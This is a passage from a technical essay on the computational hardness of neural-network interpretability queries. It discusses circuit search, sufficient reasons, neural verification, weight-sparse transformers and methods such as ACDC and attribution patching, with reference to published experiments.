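The trainer's way of avoiding hardness also depends on adjusting weights continuously. Doron-Arad shows that if each weight must come from a given finite list, training is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single example, and extra neurons no longer guarantee a fit. Circuit queries are similarly discrete, because a circuit either keeps a neuron or removes it. Doron-Arad cautions that these results have no direct implications for practical methods that restrict weights to a few values, because nobody chooses the values adversarially. Discrete choices therefore do not make a problem intractable in practice, but the analyst loses the guarantee that extra neurons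 give the trainer.

The second reason is that a trainer can measure success with little computation. With 10,000 test examples, a trainer can estimate an error rate of 5% to within about half a percentage point. An analyst can likewise check that a circuit is sufficient for a given input by running it once. But if a search finds a sufficient circuit of 20 neurons in a network of 1,000, the analyst would have to rule out about 7 × 10³⁹ circuits of 19 neurons to show by brute force that no smaller one is sufficient. If NP and coNP differ, there is in general no short proof that a circuit is the smallest possible.

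Someone training a network usually can't prove that no better weights exist, and doesn't need to. An analyst who only wants a fairly small circuit that works on a sample of inputs is in much the same position, so the precedent of training is encouraging for that goal. It offers little support for finding the smallest circuit, because the analyst often couldn't tell whether the search had succeeded.

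Developers also have some choice over which problems they train networks to solve. Gradient descent fails to learn large parities even though small networks can compute them, so its good reputation comes partly from being used on tasks where it works. Developers can abandon a model that doesn't learn, but an analyst may have to explain whichever model a company has deployed.

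## Which structures make the queries easy

Modularity makes a network easier to analyse when the modules are small and largely independent. However, some modular networks are hard to analyse and some entangled ones are easy. People who disagree about which kind training builds usually share the assumption that modularity determines how easy a network is to analyse.

### Searching one block at a time

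Suppose an analyst wants the minimum sufficient circuit of a Set Cover network with 100 set neurons, where only the set neurons can be removed. Trying every subset of them would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs. But if the sets fall into ten blocks of ten, and no element belongs to sets from two different blocks, the analyst can search each block separately while leaving the other nine intact. Each block has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, so the whole search takes 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 runs. Combining the smallest working subset from each block gives the minimum circuit.

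Links between blocks make the search slower. Call a set neuron a linking neuron if its set contains elements from more than one block. The analyst can try every combination of kept and removed linking neurons and search the blocks separately for each one.

| Linking neurons in each block | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,240 |
| 1 | 5.2 million |
| 2 | 2.7 billion |
| 5 | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |

The pattern of the links matters as well as their number. Suppose the blocks form a chain, where each block except the last has one linking neuron that affects only the next block. The analyst can start with the first block and record the smallest choice with its linking neuron kept and the smallest with it removed. The analyst then needs to consider only these two cases when searching the second block, and can repeat the step for each later block. This takes 1,024 + 9 × 2,048 = 19,456 runs, compared with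 about 2.9 million for the simpler method on the same network. *Treewidth* is a standard measure of how well a graph suits this kind of step-by-step search, and lower values are better.

Practically every weight in a trained network is non-zero, so its blocks are never perfectly separate. An analyst can still search the blocks separately if the weak links between them are, all together, too small to switch any neuron on or off. The usual measures of modularity in trained networks capture the total strength of the links between blocks. A low total does not guarantee that the blocks can be searched separately, because many weak links can add up to enough to switch a neuron.

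### Entangled but easy

A linear classifier, or perceptron, has no modules, and every input can affect its decision. Its smallest *sufficient reason*, the smallest set of input values that fixes the decision, is still easy to find. Barceló and colleagues show that sorting the inputs is enough.

For example, take five on/off inputs with weights 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1 and a bias of −10. If all five are on, the total is 7 and the answer is "yes". Switching an input off lowers the total by its weight, so the answer stays "yes" if the total drops by no more than 7. The three inputs with the smallest weights can lower it by at most 6, so fixing the other two is enough. Fixing only one input is not enough, because even if it is the one with the largest weight, the total could fall to −4.

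This works because replacing an input in a sufficient reason with a more important one always leaves the reason sufficient. The analyst can therefore rank the inputs and fix them from most to least important until the remaining inputs cannot change the decision. With 1,000 inputs, this means sorting 1,000 numbers instead of searching 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

The same method finds some circuits. In a classifier with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron adds a fixed amount to the output neuron's total on a given input. If an analyst may remove only hidden neurons, the smallest group that preserves a "yes" therefore consists of those that add the most. This is true however densely the layers are connected and however many features share a neuron, so superposition does not make this query hard. The method fails with a second hidden layer because removing a neuron from the first layer changes what neurons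 in the second contribute.

Small whole-number weights can also make queries easier. Counting how many input settings lead to a "yes" is #P-complete for linear classifiers in general, but Barceló and colleagues show that it is easy with such weights. For example, with 1,000 on/off inputs and weights between −8 and 7, the weighted sum can take at most 15,001 values. An analyst can add the inputs one at a time and count how many settings reach each value, which takes about 15 million steps. For networks with hidden layers, the counting problem stays #P-complete even with small whole-number weights.

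### Modular but hard

The block search is fast only because each block has ten set neurons. Searching ten blocks of 100 set neurons would take 10 × 2¹⁰⁰ runs, and each block could contain a hard Set Cover problem. Joining 100 copies of a hard Set Cover network only at the input and output also produces a highly modular network, but its minimum circuit contains a smallest cover in every copy, so finding it is at least as hard as solving the original problem.

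*On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) uses this kind of copying to examine why SAT solvers work so well. These programs decide whether some setting of a formula's variables makes it true, which is an NP-complete problem. Yet they easily solve industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables (Li, Chung and colleagues, *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, 2021).

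A popular explanation is that industrial formulas have *community structure*. A formula consists of clauses, each a short list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. If one links variables that share a clause, the variables in industrial formulas tend to form groups with many links inside and few between them. Modularity measures the strength of this grouping, with a maximum of 1. It is usually close to 1 for industrial formulas and close to 0 for random ones. Formulas with higher modularity also tend to take less time to solve.

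Mull and colleagues prove that high modularity alone does not make the problem easy. They start with any formula and link every variable to every other by adding clauses that don't affect whether the formula has a solution. This turns the formula into one dense community. They then make c copies with different variable names. The copies have no links between them, so the modularity is 1 − 1/c, or 0.99 for 100 copies. The copies together have a solution exactly when the original formula does, so the problem remains NP-hard for any required modularity below 1.

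This is a worst-case argument, but Mull and colleagues also prove an average-case result. They study random formulas whose variables are divided into communities, with most clauses inside a single community. If a formula with n variables has fewer than about n^(1/10) communities and no solution, the standard type of solver almost always needs exponential time to prove that it has none. The theorem covers only formulas with a few very large communities, since n^(1/10) is only ten when n is ten billion.

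Their experiments also covered formulas with more communities. Solving time still grew exponentially with the size of a community, but it depended much less on the total size of the formula. With communities of about 270 variables, formulas with 165,000 variables took about three times as long as formulas with 3,000. This resembles the block search, which takes much longer when the blocks are larger but only a little longer when there are more of them.

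Mull and colleagues also point out that community structure could help in practice without making the problem easy in theory. It might, for example, reduce the time from 2^(n^(1/2)) to 2^(n^(1/4)). Both are exponential, but for n = 10,000 the first is 2¹⁰⁰ steps and the second is 1,024. The theorem also cannot hold for very small communities, because when there are enough of them, one almost certainly contains a contradiction with a short proof, which makes the whole formula unsatisfiable.

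Li and colleagues looked for a better measure by repeatedly dividing communities into smaller ones. They used measures of this hierarchy to explain 83% of the variation in solving time across 10,869 formulas. They also distinguished formulas from different sources, such as hardware and software verification or random generation, with about 99% accuracy. Limiting the size of the smallest communities and the links between communities excludes the formulas that Mull and colleagues used to argue against ordinary modularity, but it has not led to a proof that solvers are fast on the remaining formulas.

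As of 2021, no known property of formulas both guaranteed fast solving and predicted solving times well for a large share of industrial formulas. For instance, low treewidth guarantees that a suitable algorithm is fast, but many industrial formulas are easy to solve despite having high treewidth.

So even high measured modularity in trained networks would not show that circuit queries are easy. But the queries could turn out to be easy in practice long before anyone can explain why. The comparison with industrial formulas has a weakness. Li and colleagues expect these formulas to be modular because they describe systems that people designed in a modular way, whereas nobody designs the mechanisms inside a trained network.

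### Theorems with a guarantee

A few theorems identify a property that makes a query tractable. Adolfi and colleagues prove that robustness queries for a given input are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of suspect neurons, as in the first section's example with ten suspects.

For the global query, which covers all inputs, Adolfi and colleagues' results table gives this guarantee only if the number of input neurons is also small, but in the text they claim it without that condition. With ten suspects and 20 on/off inputs, there are about a billion cases to test. Small weights, small biases and a shallow network do not make the query tractable.

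Knowing where to look helps here, but the analyst has to get that knowledge from another source. If the suspect set leaves out a backup component, the answer can be misleading.

Depth makes some difference to other queries. Barceló and colleagues study the problem of finding the smallest number of inputs that must change to flip a network's decision. They prove that, for networks whose weights have few digits, this problem is strictly easier with 6 layers than with 36, under a standard type of assumption in parameterized complexity. But it is already NP-hard with only a few layers.

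The clearest example of structure that helps is the *neural additive model*, in which a separate small network processes each input feature and the model adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) find the smallest sufficient reason for a neural additive model's decision when each feature may vary within a small range. They use a *verifier*, a program that either proves that a network's output stays above a limit or finds an input for which it does not.

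For a "yes" decision, the verifier first estimates how far each feature could lower the total, and refines these estimates until it can rank the features. It then uses binary search to find how many of the top features must stay fixed, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 features. As in a linear classifier, the ranking works because the features' effects add up, even if each one follows a complicated curve.

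Many decisions depend on combinations of features, which an additive model cannot represent. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study models that also add terms involving several features. Their example has three on/off features and two terms, one for x₁ and x₂ and one for x₂ and x₃. They ask whether fixing x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1 guarantees a positive total.

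| x₂ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is 1 either way, so the decision cannot change. But each term can fall to −2, so an analyst who added up the worst cases would get −4 and wrongly conclude that it could. The analyst has to consider the terms together because they share a feature.

Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σp2-hard even when each term involves at most a constant number of features, which makes it as hard as for neural networks in general. This is less surprising given that logical formulas can express very hard problems with only three variables per clause, provided that the clauses share variables.

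The problem becomes tractable again when the interactions are sparse. Refaeli and colleagues link any two features that appear in the same term, and treat each connected group of features as a block. If no block has more than a fixed number of features, the number of calls to a verifier and an optimisation solver grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Each call can be slow, since verification is NP-hard, but modern verifiers are often fast enough in practice. The condition is quite strict, because a chain of overlapping pairs through all the features puts them in one block.

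For models without sparse interactions, they also propose requiring that the decision stay the same even when each term separately takes its worst-case value. This test would reject a sufficient reason in the example above. Every reason it accepts is sufficient, but some may be larger than necessary.

On nine standard tabular datasets, the method for sparse models found smaller reasons on average than deleting one feature at a time. On COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, its reasons contained 19.7% of the features on average, compared with 31.5% and 23.7% for two orders of one-at-a-time deletion.

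Limiting the interactions did not reduce accuracy much. The sparse models were more accurate than models that included every pair of features on three datasets, equally accurate on four and less accurate on two, by about one percentage point or less. These are small problems, and a language model probably has to combine far more features. Allowing larger terms and blocks on one of the datasets raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% but made the exact search much harder to complete.

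### Training networks to explain themselves

Developers can also train classifiers to give short explanations. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train image and text classifiers to output a prediction together with the parts of the input that supposedly determine it. During training, they change the rest of the input and run the classifier again. The training objective penalises both a changed prediction and a long explanation.

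In their main tests on images, an attack could change every pixel outside the explanation by a small amount.

| Dataset | Share of the image in the explanation | Explanations that survived the attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7% |

These classifiers produce an explanation almost instantly, while one of the search methods took over four minutes per ImageNet image on an ordinary classifier. But this does not solve the original query, because the explanations are not guaranteed to be the smallest possible, or even sufficient, and about one in five failed the ImageNet test.

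The explanations were also small because the attack could change the image only slightly. An explanation contained about 11 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, but the other pixels still showed nearly the same digit. When the researchers trained a classifier to keep its prediction with all the other pixels set to zero, the explanations grew to about 186 pixels and accuracy fell by 1.26%.

### Training networks with simpler wiring

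Self-explaining classifiers identify parts of the input, not parts of the network. To make circuit queries easier, training has to change the network's connections. One option is to assign neurons to blocks in advance and penalise connections between blocks. Judging by the block search, the penalty should keep the blocks small and limit how many neurons have significant connections to other blocks, since reducing the total strength of these connections would not be enough. Sparse additive models are an extreme version of this, with blocks that meet only at the output.

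In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead limited the number of connections without specifying any blocks. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually lowered the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

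They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right type of quotation mark. They used a pruning method that learned which parts of the model to keep and fixed the activity of every other part at its average value. At any given level of performance on the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Removing only the circuit from the full model also badly damaged its performance on the task.

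The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons and other small units) and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies this information to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. To look for a smaller circuit, an analyst could test every set of up to eight of these 41 connections in about 123 million runs, which is feasible for such a small model. This search would not rule out a smaller circuit that uses other components.

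Another circuit decides how many brackets are needed to close a list. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model underestimate how deeply the list was nested. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes what the model does beyond the examples used to find it.

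*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports a similar contrast for single weights. One can explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights individually in weight-sparse transformers, but not in dense models. The comparison includes a sparse and a dense model trained on the same collection of simple stories.

Sparse wiring does not make the minimum-circuit query easy in the worst case. Vertex Cover remains NP-hard when no point has more than three links, and the corresponding network is sparse except at its input and output. Gao and colleagues pruned their networks with a heuristic and removed some unnecessary nodes by hand. They showed that training can produce networks in which a heuristic finds circuits small enough to understand, although each of the three circuits they studied closely still took a researcher about a day of work.

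For a model of a given total size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but makes predictions worse. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

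The sixteenfold gap is evidence that ordinary training does not favour small circuits of neurons and weights, even when a network with much smaller circuits could perform just as well. Some of the gap may come from measuring circuits in neurons and weights, because a dense model could implement a simple mechanism along directions spread over many neurons. It is also unclear whether equally good sparse alternatives exist for much larger models.

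For existing dense models, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside the dense one, with *bridges* that translate their activations at each layer. Training encourages the combined system to give the same predictions when it switches between models partway through. An analyst could then look for circuits in the sparse model, but those circuits would explain the dense model only as far as the translation is accurate. The results so far are preliminary.

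## What happens when the queries are run on trained networks

When a circuit search fails on a trained network, the network may be hard to analyse, the method may be weak, or the query may have no single useful answer. Success can also be ambiguous, because a small network might be easy to analyse whatever its weights. Only some of the experiments so far can distinguish between these explanations.

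### Circuits with a guarantee

Most circuit searches test a circuit on a sample of inputs, which guarantees nothing about other inputs. Hadad and colleagues took three images at a time and required a proof that the circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the network's for every image within a small distance of any of the three. To check this, they joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and used a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

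They started with the whole network and went through its parts once, removing a part whenever the verifier could prove that the remaining circuit still met the requirement. The parts were single neurons in the MNIST network and *filters* in the others. A filter is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in an image. For comparison, they ran the same search using only the three images themselves.

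| Task | Parts in the network | Average circuit, three images only | Average circuit, with proof | Three-image circuits that met the full requirement | Time per circuit with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
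| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The three-image searches took less than a second each. More than half of the circuits they found failed on some nearby image, but this test was stricter than the query used in the searches. Adding an average of one to three parts was enough to pass it.

The size of the circuit depends heavily on the exact query. When Hadad and colleagues increased the allowed distance tenfold for MNIST, the average circuit with a proof grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, most of the network. When they required only that the right digit keep half its lead over the runner-up, the average was 12.0. In another experiment, they let the removed parts take any values that nearby images could produce and set a strict tolerance, and the CIFAR-10 circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters.

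Hardness may also have left some circuits larger than necessary, though still sufficient. The verifier had about 45 seconds for each decision, and the CIFAR-10 searches in the table took an average of 41 seconds per filter, so some filters may have stayed in the circuit only because the verifier ran out of time.

For the MNIST network, Hadad and colleagues also calculated lower bounds on circuit size with the hitting-set method from the first section. They looked for groups of up to three neurons whose removal broke the requirement. With 34 neurons, there are 6,579 possible groups, so this took thousands of verifier calls per image. In some runs, one-at-a-time deletion found a circuit whose size matched the lower bound. The much faster search for quasi-minimal circuits gave larger ones.

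The lower bounds assume that a faithful circuit stays faithful when enlarged. Hadad and colleagues prove this for networks in which any mixture of activations from different inputs could also occur together. Ordinary networks do not strictly satisfy that condition, because the activations in one layer determine those in the next, so the proof does not seem to cover them. The bounds may still well be right, since none of the circuits they found was smaller than its bound.

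These results show that a simple search can sometimes find what is probably a minimum circuit in a trained network of 34 neurons, but not how the difficulty grows with network size or whether training contributed to the success.

### Verification as a precedent

The verifier in these experiments solves a problem that is itself NP-hard for ReLU networks, so its record on trained networks is a useful precedent. Suppose someone wants to prove that

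f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The verifier first calculates limits for each neuron. Each can output at most 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is not good enough. The verifier then splits the range at x = 0. In each half, one neuron is off and the other outputs at most 1, so f never exceeds 1.

A verifier may have to check the on and off cases separately for each neuron that could be in either state, and n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. Verification is fast when there are few such neurons, or when rough limits settle most cases early.

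*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The largest network had 138 million parameters, although some of its problems let only a single pixel vary. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

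One entrant was a deliberately simple program that looks for a counterexample, calculates limits and never splits. It ran without a graphics processor and solved 1,551 problems. A better method could solve roughly 1,600 problems that this one could not, so these failures reflect the method more than the networks.

The 94% is a success rate on problems that participants proposed and selected by vote, not on trained networks in general. Some proposers leave out problems that are too easy. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible.

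A less selective test used six image classifiers and all 10,000 test images for each. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN reached no answer in 5% of the 60,000 cases. The failure rate varied with how the network had been trained. Of two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist very small changes to the image, the narrower had a failure rate of 6.6% and the wider 14.3%. For two classifiers trained to resist changes four times as large, the rate was 1.3%, even though the verifier had to check those larger changes. But these two classified about 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 84% for the first pair.

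The verification results therefore show that a query that is hard in the worst case can be manageable on most of a set of trained networks, and that training can make it easier with some loss of accuracy. All six classifiers came from a training method designed to make robustness provable, so they are not evidence about ordinary training. Finding the smallest circuit is also a bigger task than a single verification query, because it may require running a verifier on each of many candidates.

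Most of these problems also cover only a small region around one input, whereas a global circuit query covers every input. The competition's problems come close to covering every input only for small networks, such as controllers with two to six inputs.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A verifier splits a problem into cases without knowing how the network works, so someone who understands the network may need fewer cases. Gross and colleagues test this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) explain in *Evaluating Explanations*, the method turns an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation gives a bound close to the true accuracy with little computation.

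Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that read K numbers and output the largest. If the numbers run from 0 to 63, testing every sequence takes about 17 million runs for K = 4 and about 10¹⁸ for K = 10.

A simplified version of such a model shows how a proof can be shorter. Suppose each number t in the sequence adds a(t) · v(t, c) to the score of every possible answer c, where a(t) is the attention that t receives and v(t, c) is how strongly it supports c. If the largest number is m, it beats a wrong answer c when the contributions

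d(t) = a(t) · [v(t, m) − v(t, c)]

add up to more than zero. Each number contributes separately, so the worst sequence contains m once and fills the other K − 1 places with whichever number up to m has the lowest d. The proof therefore only has to check, for every m and c, that

d(m) + (K − 1) · min d(t) > 0,

where the minimum is over all t up to m. This takes at most 64³ = 262,144 values of d, however long the sequence is. If the check fails for some m, the proof counts every sequence with that maximum as wrong, so the bound may be too low but is still valid.

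This shortcut comes from the architecture and works for any weights, including random ones, so it is not evidence that training makes networks easier to analyse. To shorten the proof further, an analyst has to use something the model learned, such as the fact that v mostly copies the number to the output. Learned structure is only approximate, so the proof also has to allow for the error.

Suppose a score contains 100 errors of size 0.1, with no pattern to their signs. They typically add up to about 1 in either direction, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the model gets it right but the proof fails. These allowances compound when the result of one step feeds into the next. Gross and colleagues call this problem *compounding structureless errors* and consider it a key obstacle.

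They found preliminary evidence that understanding a model shortens proofs about it, and that a tighter bound is a sign of a more faithful explanation. But they could not much shorten the part of the proof about what the model copies to its output, and none of the proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

A loose bound can therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or that it is good but the proof assumes an unrealistically bad combination of errors. Such a bound does not show that the network is a hard instance. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing strict guarantees with arguments about what typically happens, which is close to ARC's approach.

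### Fast heuristics for language models

Certified searches are still far from practical for large language models, so researchers rely on heuristics. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose links carry information between attention heads and other components. It works roughly as follows:

- Take a prompt and a contrasting prompt that differs in the detail of interest, such as a name.
- Starting near the output and working backwards, replace what one link carries with what it carries on the contrasting prompt.
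- If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, undo it and keep the link.
- Continue until every link has had its turn. The links that remain are the circuit.

This takes at least one run of the model per link. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect of every replacement at once. If a link normally carries the value a, and would carry a′ on the contrasting prompt, the estimated change in the output L is

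(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a.

Two ordinary runs give a and a′, and one backward pass gives all the derivatives. The researcher then keeps the links with the largest estimates. The formula assumes that the output changes linearly, which is often wrong. If L = ReLU(a − 0.5) and a falls from 1 to 0, the estimated drop in L is 1 but the actual drop is 0.5.

Redundancy causes a different problem because it can make ACDC's result depend on the order in which it tests neurons. In a small network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the input X is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose X is 1 and the contrasting input is 0. If ACDC replaces A first, the output doesn't change because B is still 1, so ACDC leaves A out. Replacing B as well would change the output, so ACDC keeps B and returns a correct circuit. If it had started with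 B, it would have returned A.

Attribution patching tests each neuron with the rest of the network intact. Replacing either neuron alone has no effect, so both estimates are zero. A researcher who discards links with small estimates would discard both, and the output would change to 0. The network is very easy to analyse, so the failure is due entirely to the method.

On larger models, researchers usually judge these methods by whether they recover circuits already found by hand. Syed, Rager and Conmy reported in 2023 that attribution patching outperformed ACDC by this measure. However, the hand-found circuits may be incomplete or include unnecessary parts.

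Shi and colleagues (2024) tested circuits directly, using statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on it, and whether all its parts are necessary. Circuits that researchers had built into synthetic models did well, while those found in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. This is a rare comparison of constructed and trained networks, but the constructed ones were designed to be easy to interpret. Their success shows that the tests can recognise a clean circuit, but it is not evidence about hard cases like the Set Cover network.

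Friedman and colleagues (2024) reported that simplified versions of a transformer could match it on its training data but behave differently on new kinds of input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites more recent evidence that circuits often fail to generalise and that minor experimental choices can change which circuit a method finds. Sampling error, rough estimates and redundancy can each produce such results, even when the query is easy to answer.

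### Several correct answers

In the network with neurons A and B, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output exactly. Preferring smaller circuits rules out only {A, B}. The two neurons are interchangeable, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between {A} and {B}.

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. Many incompatible circuits remained even when they required each circuit to be both faithful and minimal. Their search was exhaustive, so these circuits remained because the query itself has several correct answers, not because the search was weak.

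One remedy is to require that a circuit also predict the results of interventions. Suppose an analyst sets A to 1 while the input X is 0. The full network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} does not include A and wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} predicts every result, but it includes both neurons, so the query no longer identifies a smaller part of the network. In a large network, redundant parts may take over from one another only in certain contexts, and the analyst would not know in advance which interventions could distinguish them.

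A query can have several answers without being hard, as the earlier superposition example showed. When two searches return different circuits for the same behaviour, both searches may have worked correctly.

A query can also have a correct but useless answer. In one of Hadad and colleagues' MNIST runs, the search removed every neuron because the empty circuit happened to meet the requirement. They excluded this case from their results.

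### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the ones that would appear to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability researchers need a similar check, comparing a method's results on trained networks with its results on networks with random weights. Its experiments use *probes*, small models that predict a piece of information from a layer's activity. In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activity of BERT, an early language model. They did much better than guessing at every layer. But probes also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights,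 and at no layer were the trained model's results statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies.

Random layers can preserve information already present in the words. In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activity of the model Pythia-160m. Probes on the word vectors that enter the first layer explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the last layer, probes explained about 38% when the layers had random weights, and clearly more when the model was trained. Training therefore improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

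For circuits, as opposed to probes, the paper relies on other studies, including one by Méloux and colleagues that found many incompatible explanations even for random networks. The comparison with the salmon is less exact here, because a random network does compute something, and a subset of its neurons may really reproduce its output. A search that returns such a subset has answered the query correctly, but the existence of a circuit does not show that the network has learned a mechanism. Measuring whether circuits in trained networks are smaller, or easier to find, than those in random ones would be more informative.

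### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether training makes circuit queries easier. Testing this would require running the same query with the same solver on several kinds of network of equal size.

| Network | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Trained from many random seeds | How quickly search time grows on the networks of interest |
| Trained, with the weights shuffled within each layer | Whether the arrangement of the weights matters, or only their sizes |
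| Constructed from hard Set Cover problems | Whether the networks are large enough for hard cases to be slow |
| Trained, then rewritten to compute the same function differently | Whether the wiring matters when the function stays the same |

The networks also have to cover a wide range of sizes. Suppose an exact search takes time proportional to 2^(n/10) on one kind of network with n parts, and to n^3.5 on another. Between 34 and 72 parts, the range of Hadad and colleagues' three larger networks, both times increase about 14-fold, so researchers could not distinguish the two growth rates using only networks in that range. Between 72 and 1,000 parts, the first time increases about 10²⁸-fold and the second about 10,000-fold.

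The verification competition already includes parts of this comparison. One set of problems uses 100 networks that encode random logical formulas, and another uses randomly generated networks of a special type. A third set pairs trained networks with rewritten versions that compute the same function but are harder to verify.

A small example shows how such rewriting can work. If the total z arriving at a ReLU neuron is always between 1 and 3, the neuron is always on and simply outputs z. One can replace it with

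2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which also equals z. Both new neurons switch at z = 2, so the verifier now has two undecided neurons where it had none. The function is unchanged, but the wiring has become harder to verify.

The competition results still don't settle the question, even for verification. The problem sets differ in network size, time limit and the property to prove, so their solving rates are not comparable. The formulas are meant to catch verifiers that give wrong answers, and they have at most 100 variables, so a modern SAT solver can solve them easily. A constructed network is a useful control only if it is large enough to be slow to verify.

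A deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output for every input, so its circuits could be small for a trivial reason. Shuffled networks might have the same problem, so researchers would have to check that the networks they compare are similarly sensitive to their inputs. They should also use at least two solvers that use different methods. If only one solver slows down on trained networks, the slowdown probably comes from that solver's method.

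For local queries, this comparison could start with much larger networks than Hadad and colleagues used, because checking each circuit takes a single run instead of a proof.
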